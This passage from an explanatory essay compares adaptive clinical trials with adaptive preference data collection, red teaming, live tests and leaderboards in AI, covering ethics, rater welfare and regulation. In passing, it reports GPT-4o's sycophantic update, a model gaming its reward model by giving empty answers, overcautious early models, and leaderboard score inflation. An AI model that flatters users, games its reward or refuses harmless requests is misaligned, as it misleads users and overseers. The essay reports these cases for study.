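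Adaptive assignment can't have contributed much to REMAP-CAP's tocilizumab result, because the investigators split patients almost evenly, with 353 assigned to tocilizumab and 402 to the control group. They assigned only 48 to sarilumab, so its lower death rate is weak evidence that it works better than tocilizumab. The trial shows that a platform with repeated interim analyses can answer an urgent question quickly, but the tocilizumab comparison would have been just as precise with ordinary randomization.

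### How many preference judgements can selection save?

The largest reported savings for preference data come from ActiveUltraFeedback, in which a rule picks two answers from a pool written by 30 models. Melikidze and colleagues collected about 60,000 comparisons with each rule, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set with direct preference optimization. They also trained reward models on the same data.

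The table shows gains over the starting model, in percentage points. The first is an average over tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference.

| How pairs were chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Language model's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
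| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The two new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, clearly beat random selection. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen comparisons to match training on the full set without active selection. Language models trained on comparisons chosen by older adaptive rules did worse than those trained on random ones, so adapting towards the wrong goal can waste judgements.

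AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, accounts for more than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's lead over random selection and about two-thirds of DeltaUCB's. On the test of following instructions, DeltaUCB did slightly worse than random selection, although the difference was too small to mean much.

The method in the last row of the table trained the best language model without adapting to anything. It always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it uses no judgements. Most of the gain from the new rules may therefore come from the sharp contrast between good and bad answers rather than from adaptation. Adaptation seems to matter more for making the data useful for reward models and other training algorithms. The fixed Qwen pairs produced by far the worst reward model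 and did much less well with two other algorithms, IPO and SimPO, while the new rules did well with all three algorithms.

Generating answers also costs money. The new rules require 300,000 answers to collect 10,000 comparisons, since all 30 models must respond to every prompt. Random selection can choose two models before they answer, so 60,000 comparisons require only 120,000 answers. The new rules save money if judgements are expensive, as when doctors or lawyers make them, but may not if the judge is a cheap AI model.

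### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection when a model learns from comparisons of its own answers. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an old, weak reward model, to versions of GPT-5.

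In the harmlessness tests with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection did better than active selection for all three models. A version of Llama beat its starting point 85.5% of the time after training on random pairs and 78.5% after training on actively selected ones. The figures were 85.1% and 66.4% for a small Qwen model, and 68.5% and 65.1% for Gemma. With a strong open reward model as the judge, the two methods were usually within a few points. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

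This seems to contradict the results from ActiveUltraFeedback, since both projects looked for large differences in quality. A likely reason is that the pools of answers differed. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a good rule can find large differences, while answers from a single model are much more alike. For the same reason, adaptive assignment helps more in a trial with several bad treatments than in one with two similar treatments. But Oh and colleagues also selected prompts and used a different measure of quality, so the pool may not be the whole explanation.

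Active selection seemed to prevent some training failures. When Gemma trained on random pairs with Beaver, a safety reward model, as the judge, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points. With selected pairs, it barely changed. The 9.6-point average covers only three runs and has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is what one very bad run and two normal ones would produce. Llama had a similar problem with DeBERTa as the judge. A few more runs could considerably change the estimated benefit.

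The win rates would not have revealed such a collapse. In one example with Gemma and Beaver, the model eventually gave empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, while its win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%. Any claim that a selection rule saves data therefore needs a test that does not rely on the judge used in training.

Zhao and Jun report a more modest success for their rule, which selects near-ties whose winner is still uncertain. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in batches of 50 comparisons. Across 50 runs, models trained on the comparisons their rule selected predicted human preferences more accurately than models trained on comparisons selected at random or by four other methods.

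They then used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts. Their rule beat all five alternatives at every budget they tried, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. They adjusted only the final layer of the reward model, which makes the comparison between rules cleaner but leaves open whether their rule would help as much when training changes the whole model.

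Their theory suggests the gain should be large when some comparisons are much closer than others. Suppose a reward model has $d$ separate features to learn, with one comparison for each. All but one of the comparisons have a clear winner, and the last has a score difference of only $\varepsilon$. A rule that spreads judgements evenly needs a number of judgements proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, because it tests every feature as thoroughly as the hardest one. A rule that focuses on the near-tie needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 15 features and a difference of 0.1, these come to 1,500 and 115, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms. If all 15 comparisons had a difference of 0.1, both rules would need about 1,500.

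The best rule also depends on the task and the number of judgements. On the Anthropic data, D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Choosing the contests predicted to be closest started badly but eventually did almost as well as Zhao and Jun's rule. In Zhao and Jun's tests with artificial data, however, choosing the closest contests did far worse than random selection, because those contests all concerned much the same feature and the other features received few judgements.

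These gains have appeared in some settings but not others. Melikidze and colleagues' new rules worked with four prompt sets and three training algorithms, but always with the same starting model. On two of the prompt sets, the original data still trained better reward models. Oh and colleagues varied the model and found no reliable gain, but they tried only one rule. None of the three projects trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so a developer of a much larger one would need to compare against random selection again before counting on any saving.

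### Do failures teach more than ordinary examples?

A similar comparison for safety training would train one copy of a model on red-teaming examples and another copy on an equal number of ordinary examples. None of these studies made that comparison. Oh and colleagues' harmlessness tests come closest, but both methods drew on the same collection of prompts.

There is good reason to expect red teaming to help. If a model fails on 1% of ordinary prompts, 10,000 of them would reveal about 100 failures to correct. Testers who succeed in 10% of their attempts would find about 1,000 failures in 10,000 attempts. The comparison should count all 10,000 attempts, because counting only the successful ones would make red teaming appear to need a tenth as many attempts as it did.

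A larger set of failures may also be less varied. If the 1,000 failures come from 20 tricks, the model may learn to resist those tricks and little else, while the 100 ordinary failures could cover many unrelated problems. Training on dangerous requests can also make a model too cautious, as Anthropic found when some of its early models gave exaggerated warnings. A fair test would need to measure failures in ordinary use, resistance to attacks by a different team, and needless refusals of harmless requests, since red teaming could easily do better on the second measure and worse on the third.

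## Who benefits from adapting and who bears the risk

In trials with two treatments, adapting rarely saves many patients, so its supporters also defend it on ethical grounds. They argue that doctors should not keep giving half their patients a treatment that is doing worse. Opponents reply that doctors who trust the evidence should not give that treatment to anyone. Both arguments concern patients, and few people in AI work are in a patient's position.

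### The trial's patients and those who fall ill later

The statistician Donald Berry has argued for adapting since the 1970s. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) recalls that Berry accepted assigning the first few patients by the roll of a die, but thought it unethical to keep doing this once some treatments were doing poorly. He learned that investigators avoided the dilemma by not looking at the results, which he also considers unethical. *Ethics and ECMO*, his 1989 comment on the Harvard trial, promised a more ethical approach to medical research than randomized trials. Truog's *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials* quotes Berry's "resounding no" to the question of whether the information was worth the extra deaths that the doctors expected.

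Berry's principle is that a patient in the trial matters exactly as much as one who falls ill after it. This does not always favour adapting. Suppose an adaptive rule produces $g$ more successes within the trial but lowers the chance of identifying the better treatment by $c$. If the success rates differ by $\delta$ and $N$ later patients will receive whichever treatment the trial picks, adapting does more good than harm only if

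$$g > N\,\delta\,c$$

In the earlier simulations of 200 patients, where the treatments' success rates differed by ten percentage points, Thompson sampling gained five successes. If it also made identifying the better treatment two percentage points less likely, the expected loss among later patients would exceed that gain once there were more than 2,500 of them. Berry contrasts Tay-Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States, with coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people there a year. On these figures, adapting would be worthwhile for Tay-Sachs but a mistake for coronary artery disease.

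Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz called adding up successes in this way collective ethics. Individual ethics, in their terms, requires giving each patient the best treatment available at the time. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, argues that adaptive randomization cannot claim to serve individual ethics, because the justification for giving some patients the apparently worse treatment is that most get the better one. Sim cites Richard Royall, who held that a doctor with enough evidence to lower the odds of assigning treatment B must give the next patient treatment A rather than randomize.

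Royall's objection is strong against the claim that adapting fulfils a doctor's duty to each patient, but weaker against the more modest claim that adapting is an improvement. Christopher Palmer, whom Sim also quotes, thinks odds of 9:1 are better for participants than 1:1. A patient who could enter either trial would probably agree, provided the odds usually favoured the better treatment.

### What equipoise requires

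If doctors had to be personally undecided before randomizing anyone, Royall's objection would rule out most ordinary trials too. Charles Fried introduced that requirement as equipoise. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman replaced it with clinical equipoise, which requires disagreement or uncertainty among expert clinicians. A doctor who prefers treatment A may enrol patients in a trial of A against B, as long as other competent doctors would recommend B.

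*Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2017) gives the example of high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer. Many doctors were convinced it was better than standard chemotherapy, while others thought it would probably do harm. If each doctor had to be undecided about which treatment was better, nobody could have run a trial to settle the matter. That requirement would also permit trials of little value, such as one comparing treatments that everyone already knows to be equally good.

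Critics of adaptive randomization, notably the cancer researcher Scott Saxman, argue that equipoise ends as soon as the odds of being assigned each treatment change. London replies that they are treating the odds as one doctor's beliefs, and suggests treating them instead as the shares of experts who favour each treatment. If 60 of 100 experts favour treatment A, 30 favour B and 10 favour C, a patient who saw one of them at random would have a 60% chance of getting A. If new results persuade 20 of B's supporters to switch to A, the chances become 80%, 10% and 10%. Giving someone C is permissible as long as a reasonable minority of experts would recommend it. Once none would, the trial has to drop C, because patients should not face even a small chance of getting an unacceptable treatment.

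London's account shows that unequal odds can be ethical, but it is a less persuasive defence of the rules trials actually use. In the earlier example, Thompson's rule reached 90% odds after only eight patients, whose results would hardly persuade most of B's supporters to switch. A rule that followed expert opinion would change the odds much more slowly, and nobody polls the experts to find out how fast. Sim adds that if unequal odds are acceptable anyway, the account gives little reason to keep changing them.

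*Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) urged investigators to justify either kind of design by the value of its evidence, the harm it avoids and the resources it uses. Colin Begg, who had criticised both ECMO trials in 1989, responded that response-adaptive randomization is "explicitly unethical". Baas, London and colleagues replied that he was requiring expert opinion to be evenly split. They argued that if 40% of experts would give a treatment to all their patients, it can't be wrong to give a trial patient some chance of receiving it.

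*New oncology trial designs and equipoise* (Kimmelman, 2026) proposes a more practical test, which is that trials should start when experts are most divided and end when they agree, because this yields the most useful information per patient. By that standard, adapting usually does badly in trials of two treatments but much better in trials of several, where it can move patients away from failing drugs.

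In *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) think equipoise is hard to apply when a trial keeps adding treatments or merges an early study with a later one. They ask who should check for it again each time the trial changes. Kimmelman replies that designers should build these checks into the trial, with thresholds of evidence they set beforehand.

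### Larger trials and unequal odds

In 2015 Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman asked in an article whether adaptive allocation is ethical, and several statisticians and ethicists replied. Jack Lee defended it, arguing that keeping the odds of assignment fixed means ignoring information relevant to patients' welfare. Steven Joffe and Susan Ellenberg were among those who warned that an adaptive trial may need so many more patients that more of them end up on the worse treatment, even though they make up a smaller share of the trial.

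The earlier formula for unequal splits suggests that this is less common than it sounds. If outcomes vary equally on both treatments and the better one gets a steady share $\rho$ of the patients, the number on the worse one is

$$n_{\text{worse}}=\frac{n_{\text{equal}}}{4\rho}$$

where $n_{\text{equal}}$ is the size of an equally randomized trial with the same precision. If that trial needs 200 patients, 100 of them get the worse treatment. A 75:25 split needs 267 patients, but only 67 get the worse treatment. The number rises when the odds swing from one treatment to the other, as in the time-trend example that needed 556 patients, with 278 on each treatment. The warning therefore applies mainly to volatile rules.

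Saxman objects that patients who enter early bear more of the risk than patients who enter late. Berry calculates the best strategy for a disease with only four patients and two treatments about which nothing is known. The patients' chances of success are 50%, 58%, 56% and 58%, in order of arrival. Each would have a 50% chance if the doctors ignored the results. Adapting neither helps nor harms the first patient, so this inequality is easier to defend than one that lowers early patients' chances to raise those of later patients.

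Patients who can wait might do better by joining late, but Sim notes that they cannot all do so, and Hey and Kimmelman pointed out that the sickest often cannot wait. Late patients who are assigned the losing treatment have a stronger complaint, because the evidence against it may be considerable by then. Investigators need to explain why that evidence justifies changing the odds of assignment but not stopping the trial. Berry's designs partly answer this by allowing a treatment's odds to fall to zero.

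### Consent in the Harvard trial

The Harvard doctors used a consent scheme that Marvin Zelen, who also proposed play-the-winner, had published in 1979. They randomized each baby first and asked for consent only if the baby was assigned to ECMO. Ten babies were assigned to conventional care, and four of them died. As Worrall (2008) recounts in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, nobody told the parents of these ten babies that their child was in a trial, or that other babies in it were getting ECMO.

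Truog, a specialist in intensive care and medical ethics at Harvard, says in the scheme's defense that the babies on conventional care received the treatment they would have received without the trial, and that it might have been cruel to tell parents about a machine their child could not have. But he also asks what a bereaved parent would have thought on learning of the trial later, and concludes that the scheme is probably unacceptable. The federal office that protected research subjects reprimanded the hospital. The office's director, Charles McCarthy, said the hospital's review board had made decisions that belonged to the parents.

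Worrall thinks whether the three ECMO trials were ethical depends on how good the evidence for ECMO already was. If only randomized trials count as evidence, the doctors had little reliable information to withhold, and all three trials were ethical. But if the Michigan group's earlier results count, there was good reason to think conventional care inferior before any of the trials began, and all three were unethical. Worrall leans towards the second view because he finds it hard to see how better nursing or a different mix of babies could have turned roughly 80% mortality into 80% survival.

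Such reasoning calls for caution. Worrall himself cites a 1977 review in which only 49% of new treatments in surgery and anaesthesia succeeded in randomized trials, although their inventors usually expected them to succeed. Survival with conventional care at Harvard also turned out far better than the old records suggested. But doubts about ECMO don't justify the silence, because parents could have heard both the evidence and the reasons to distrust it. In the early 1990s, Truog argued for a large observational study of ECMO instead of randomized trials. Bluhm writes in *The epistemology and ethics of chronic disease research* (2010) that this argument relied on ECMO being an unusual case.

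Adaptive randomization makes honest consent harder. Sim argues that interim results strong enough to change the odds of getting each treatment are strong enough to share with patients, including those already enrolled. Patients who learned they were on the treatment that was doing worse might then drop out. Some patients already mistakenly assume that a trial doctor picks the treatment that suits them personally, and hearing that the odds depend on the results could reinforce this belief. Kimmelman would ask patients for consent again whenever a trial crosses an important threshold. That seems workable for a trial with two or three planned changes, but hardly for one that recalculates the odds after every patient.

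### The dispute over Ebola trials

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 and 2015 killed more than 11,000 people and raised the same questions on a larger scale. Some doctors and ethicists argued that Ebola was so deadly that nobody could ethically randomize patients to supportive care alone. They objected to randomization itself, whether the odds of being assigned each treatment stayed fixed or changed during the trial. A World Health Organization panel supported giving unproven drugs outside trials under close monitoring, according to *Ethics of emerging infectious disease outbreak responses*.

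A committee of the US National Academies later rejected the argument against randomizing. *Ethics of randomized trials in a public health emergency* (London, Omotade et al., 2018) summarizes its reasons. About 90% of new drugs prove ineffective, and an untested drug could make a very sick patient worse. Much of the public faith in "secret serums" arose because foreign aid workers who received experimental drugs often survived, but those workers had also flown home to far better hospital care.

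The record of the trials supports the committee, with some qualifications. The favipiravir trial in Guinea gave the drug to every participant and compared them with earlier patients. *Discovering Drugs for the Treatment of Ebola Virus* reports that many researchers found the results hard to interpret, which is unsurprising because the death rate changed during the epidemic. But a randomized trial of another drug, ZMapp, was also inconclusive because it enrolled too few patients. Brueckner, Titman and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic*, note that most planned trials reached no conclusion before the epidemic ended. Using case records from the epidemic, they found that designs with frequent chances to stop early did better than designs with a single analysis at the end.

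*Evaluating Clinical Trial Designs for Investigational Treatments of Ebola Virus Disease* simulated a compromise in which a programme first gives a drug to everyone and randomizes only if the results are neither very good nor very bad. In the simulations, this programme rolled out highly effective drugs faster than randomized trials did and gave ineffective ones to fewer patients. The simulations assumed that half of patients survived on ordinary care, but survival rates like this one shifted in the real epidemic.

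A vaccine trial in Guinea randomized participants without denying anyone the vaccine. *Ebola vaccine development plan* describes how investigators traced the contacts of each new patient and randomized whole groups of them to vaccination at once or after 21 days. Nobody in the groups vaccinated at once developed Ebola ten or more days after contact. People in the delayed groups still bore a risk, because they could catch Ebola and die of it during the three-week wait. London and colleagues report that one randomized drug trial and three randomized vaccine trials went ahead late in the epidemic, after researchers had explained them properly to local communities. This is good evidence against the claim that people there would never accept randomization.

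### Raters are not patients

A person paid to compare two answers does not have to rely on either of them. A rater shown a hundred bad answers is no worse off than one shown a hundred good ones, unless the answers are distressing. Berry's argument for following the evidence therefore mostly does not apply here. In the formula above, $g$ is close to zero, and almost everyone who benefits from adapting is a later user.

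Developers have more freedom than doctors. They can keep collecting comparisons of poor answers as long as the comparisons are informative. They have no ethical reason to use a rule that favours the leading model, such as Thompson sampling, so the case for one depends on whether it produces better data. Raters have other interests, including fair pay, and users have an interest in whose preferences the raters represent. These interests don't depend much on whether the next comparison goes to the leading model.

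### Users in live tests

Chatbot users whom a company assigns to a new version are much closer to patients. They ask questions because they want answers, and they may act on those answers. Most differences between versions are trivial, but they matter more when someone asks about a drug overdose or confides every night in an AI character like those in Meta's week-long tests.

A company that runs such a test without telling anyone discloses less than the Harvard doctors did, because they asked for consent from the parents of babies who would get the new treatment. Asking every user before every small change would be impractical, and most people would stop reading the requests. A reasonable compromise would be to tell users that tests take place, let them opt out, and ask explicitly before a test that could affect someone's health or safety.

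London's rule about gambles applies here almost unchanged. If no competent safety reviewer would approve a version for general release, it is also wrong to give it to 1% of users. Among acceptable versions, the case for adapting during the test is weak. A week's test covers few of the people who will eventually use the model, so choosing the better version reliably matters more than giving the test group a slightly better week. The company can also switch that group to the better version afterwards, though this cannot undo bad advice that someone has already followed.

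### When approval is a poor measure of benefit

Adapting also assumes that the outcome being counted is good for people. Survival clearly is, but a thumbs-up may not be, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

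OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

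An adaptive live test could have made this worse. Suppose 60 of 100 users approve of a flattering version and 50 of 100 approve of an honest one. Thompson sampling would give the next user about a 92% chance of getting the flattering version. The calculation is correct, and more data would raise that chance further. An equal split would at least have limited the flattering version to half the users in the test.

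Trials face a milder form of this problem. Sim points out that investigators can adapt only to outcomes that arrive quickly, which may not be the ones that matter most to patients. Thumbs-up ratings arrive within seconds, but the effects of bad advice on someone's marriage or health may take months to appear, and the company may never learn of them. A developer who adapts to quick ratings therefore needs a separate check for harm that can override those ratings, including the judgement of testers who can't yet quantify their concerns.

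### People who look for failures

Red teamers and safety raters have more at stake than other raters because some of the material they read is disturbing, and selecting for failures gives them more of it. A worker who reads 200 passages a day would see four disturbing ones if the share were 2%, and 80 if the selection rule raised it to 40%. Workers may not have to read more disturbing passages in total to find a given number of failures, but they get fewer ordinary ones in between. If the developer keeps their hours the same, their total exposure rises too.

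The best-known account of harm is Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (*TIME*, January 2023). Workers at the outsourcing company Sama labelled passages about child sexual abuse, murder and torture to train a filter. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions. They said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said 70. Four interviews cannot establish how common such harm was, but they show that text alone can cause it.

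Content moderators do similar work for social media companies. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) reports more psychological distress among surveyed moderators who saw distressing material more often. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the material caused the distress, but the result fits what the workers in Kenya described.

Red teaming need not be so harmful. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) surveyed some of its crowdworkers and found that they generally enjoyed the task and reported little negative emotion. These workers had received warnings and could choose topics they were comfortable with, and people who disliked the work may have left before the survey. The workers also chose their own attacks, which is very different from reading whatever a program has ranked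 as most likely to be harmful.

A developer can cap the share of disturbing items in any worker's queue, much as the ARREST trial limited its randomization odds. Software can label the obvious cases so that people see only the doubtful ones. Workers should also be able to skip an item without losing pay. The cap slows the search, and skipped items leave gaps in the data that the developer must record. These drawbacks are worth accepting because a red teamer, unlike a patient in an adaptive trial, has no chance of getting the better treatment in return for the risk.

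## Advance rules, hidden interim results and what regulators ask for

Drug regulators have mostly stayed out of the argument over whether adapting a trial is fair to patients. Their job is to decide whether a finished trial is good evidence that a drug works, and investigators who can change a trial while watching its results can spoil that evidence in many ways. Over about twenty years, regulators settled on a compromise that lets a company adapt a trial if it writes down the rule before the first patient enrols, explains why the trial needs it, and keeps the interim results from the people who run the trial. AI developers work under few such restrictions, although some would be easy to adopt.

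### From 2007 to the international draft

In a 2007 paper on adaptive trials, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted changes at an interim analysis if the statistical method fully controlled the false positive rate, and warned companies not to use adaptation to avoid careful planning. In its 2010 draft guidance, the FDA separated designs that statisticians understood well, such as stopping early by a preset rule, from those they understood less well. It put response-adaptive randomization in the second group and advised caution in using it to confirm that a drug works.

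*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs* (Mezher, 2019) reported that the FDA had replaced its 2010 document. In the new guidance, the FDA took a milder view of response-adaptive randomization, which it thought would not generally cause extra false positives if the analysis suited the design. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, the guidance also let a trial's monitoring committee depart from the planned algorithm.

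By then the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, had started work on a single guideline called E20. In its *E20 Final Concept Paper* (2019), ICH expected the work to take three or four years, but the draft alone took until June 2025. The FDA issued the draft for comment that September, marked as not yet for implementation.

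ICH did not complete E20 at its June 2026 assembly. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists only one guideline completed there, an annex on good clinical practice. The next assembly was due to meet in Prague on 17 and 18 November. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH announced the adoption of a guideline on drug stability the following day, but it is unconfirmed whether ICH also adopted E20. European regulators' preliminary work plan, presented by Roes, includes revising their own guidance on adaptive designs to take account of E20, starting in 2026 or 2027.

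### A rule written in advance

Under the FDA draft, a company that wants to adapt a confirmatory trial must give a "clear and compelling justification" and compare its design with alternatives, including a non-adaptive one. It must specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the rule for acting on their results, and the final analysis. Regulators also want few adaptations in confirmatory trials, because a company with many open questions probably needs another exploratory trial.

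Investigators do not always have to follow the written rule exactly. Suppose a trial compares two doses of a drug and plans to continue with whichever works better. At the interim analysis they work about equally well, but the higher dose has an unexpected side effect. The regulators prefer statistical methods that remain valid if the committee then picks the lower dose. Some methods control false positives only if the investigators follow the rule exactly, and a company that uses one has to say so in the protocol.

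When nobody can calculate a design's false positive rate directly, the company has to estimate it by simulation. The FDA draft suggests 100,000 or more simulated trials for each scenario. For a true rate of 2.5%, that gives a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points from 1,000 simulations. Running more simulations doesn't help with scenarios the company left out. For example, a company that simulated Thompson's rule only for treatments that work half the time would miss the extra false positives that appear when both treatments nearly always work. The regulators therefore ask the company to justify its claim that the scenarios cover everything plausible.

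Regulators also prefer estimates with little or no bias, even if these vary more, because errors that favour new drugs would add up over many approvals. Machine learning researchers usually try to minimise total error instead.

### What the draft asks of adaptive randomization

Regulators' main concern about response-adaptive randomization is time trends. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to consider how long the trial will last and how likely care or the mix of patients is to change, for example during an epidemic.

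One solution it describes is to change the odds only once or a few times, and to combine the stages with weights fixed in advance. With two equal stages, the investigators calculate the usual test statistic separately for each, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and then use

$$Z=\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The odds stay constant within each stage, so a time trend affects both treatments equally on average. If the treatments are equally good, $Z_2$ follows the same bell curve whatever happened in the first stage, and the false positive rate stays at its planned level.

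The weights have to be fixed beforehand because investigators who chose them later could favour the stage with the better result. If they reported only the better of the two stages, the false positive rate would rise from 2.5% to 4.9%.

The method protects against false positives but cannot recover the precision lost when groups are unequal in size. Suppose each stage has 100 patients, the first stage splits them evenly, and the true difference between treatments is 0.4 standard deviations.

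| Split in the second stage | Average $Z_2$ | Power of the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 2.0 | 81% |
| 67:33 | 1.9 | 78% |
| 80:20 | 1.6 | 72% |
| 90:10 | 1.2 | 62% |

Nearly all of this loss comes from the uneven split. With an 80:20 split, the best possible weights would add less than one percentage point of power. The regulators also accept randomization tests to protect against trends. They note, however, that a trial using these tests may have less power than one with fixed odds, as the simulations of the Gittins rule showed.

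A rule that assigns more patients to the treatment that seems more effective may also collect too little data on one that works slightly less well but is safer. Suppose a trial of 600 patients assigns only 60 to the less effective treatment, and none of them has a serious side effect. The true rate could be as high as about 5%. With 300 patients and no cases, the upper limit would be about 1%. If the more effective drug causes serious side effects in 2% of patients, only the larger group would be enough to show that the other drug is safer. A developer who sends most comparisons to the most helpful model can likewise learn too little about a less helpful model that might be safer.

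The FDA draft discourages deterministic rules such as play-the-winner, because doctors could predict the next assignment. That concern matters less in AI work, where people don't usually hold back a prompt until a favoured model is due. Developers still need some randomness so that they can reweight the data later.

### Who sees the interim results

A trial can adapt only if someone sees its interim results. The FDA draft gives this job to an independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no other role in the trial and no conflict of interest. At least one must be a statistician who knows the methods. A separate group of statisticians, preferably from outside the company, prepares the reports. The committee tells the company what to change without revealing the results behind its recommendation. If it recommends stopping early, it may share enough of the results for the company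 to decide whether to stop.

Interim results are kept secret to prevent changes in behaviour that no statistical method can undo. A doctor who hears that the new drug is behind may stop enrolling sicker patients, and patients already taking it may drop out. People may also read too much into a small early difference. The overall results can be hidden even in trials where everyone knows which treatment each patient gets.

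Adaptive randomization makes interim results harder to hide because the assignment odds are calculated from them. Suppose a trial uses the damped version of Thompson's rule with an exponent of 1/2, and a doctor learns that the next patient has a 75% chance of getting treatment A. The doctor can reverse the formula to get a 90% probability that A is better. Under the square-root rule, a target of 60% for A means that its estimated success rate is 2.25 times that of B. Doctors who don't know the exact odds can estimate them by counting recent assignments, unless the treatments look identical.

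The regulators suggest rules under which many different results lead to the same change. For example, a trial could limit the randomization odds to 1:1 or 2:1, so that a switch would reveal that one treatment was ahead but not by how much. The company can keep the details in a confidential document and have the randomization system update the odds without involving company staff.

This secrecy conflicts with Sim's argument for telling patients the interim results. In its draft, the FDA asks only that consent forms explain that the trial may change and why. Telling patients the current odds would be more honest, but could damage the trial they agreed to join.

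### What the drug industry objected to

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the EMA received 22 comments on the guideline. Most of the groups quoted welcomed a common guideline, but two complained that adaptive designs needed far more justification than fixed ones.

In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) argued that a trial with no interim analysis can keep treating patients long after it should have stopped, so companies should often have to justify *not* adapting. It complained that regulators had stopped separating well understood designs from less well understood ones and now treated them all as less well understood. It also wanted more attention to the faults of ordinary trials, which can also overestimate the effect of the best of several treatments.

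EFPIA also objected to the flexible rules. Methods that let a committee depart from the plan can be so conservative that the trial loses the efficiency adapting was supposed to provide. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, whose members run trials for drug companies, worried that small firms could not afford to compare many candidate designs. It asked that the amount of work depend on the size of the adaptation.

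Some of these commenters have a commercial interest in adaptive trials. One of EFPIA's comments opens with the same words as a document by Berry Consultants (2025), a company that designs such trials and that Donald Berry co-founded. That interest does not make their arguments wrong. The case for equal treatment is strong for early stopping, which has well-known benefits, and the draft itself says that a carefully planned option to stop early may add very little uncertainty. The case is weaker for adaptive randomization with two treatments, where the gain in power is small at best and time trends add a risk that fixed odds avoid, so it seems reasonable to ask a company why it needs such a design.

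### Private tests and public leaderboards

An AI developer usually sees every interim result and can change the selection rule at any time. This is often useful, but makes it easy to find differences that do not exist. Suppose two models are equally good, and a developer checks the votes after each of ten equal batches, stopping as soon as the usual test shows a difference at the 5% level. The developer will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time.

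Choosing among many versions has a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined Chatbot Arena, found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If 27 versions were equally good, the top scorer would, by luck alone, average about two standard errors above its true level, or about 20 points if the standard error were 10 points.

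The paper also argued that the site's data went mostly to a few companies. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Such access produces scores inflated by luck, and it can also help a company train its models to suit the site's voters. The paper called for a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing their scores.

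LMArena, which ran the site, disputed these conclusions. It said that any developer could ask for private tests and that testing more versions was not unfair to others. It also objected to the paper's simulation of the effect, arguing that the best of several versions may really be better than the rest. It said that it published scores only for models that the public could use and saw no sense in publishing scores for others, but it was open to changing how it chose which models to match.

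Both sides have a point, because private testing can both improve a model and exaggerate its score. A drug company may also test several doses and continue with the best one. The size of the exaggeration depends on which votes the published score includes. If luck has raised the chosen version's score by 20 points and the site adds an equal number of new votes, about 10 points of the error remain. With nine times as many new votes, about 2 points remain. A score based only on votes cast after the choice would not have this bias, and the site could publish it without revealing anything about the rejected versions.

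New votes on the same site can't correct for training a model to suit that site's voters. The Llama 4 release also had a simpler problem, because Meta advertised the ranking of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released for download. That ranking was poor evidence about the released model, however carefully the site counted the votes. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

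### What AI developers have to document

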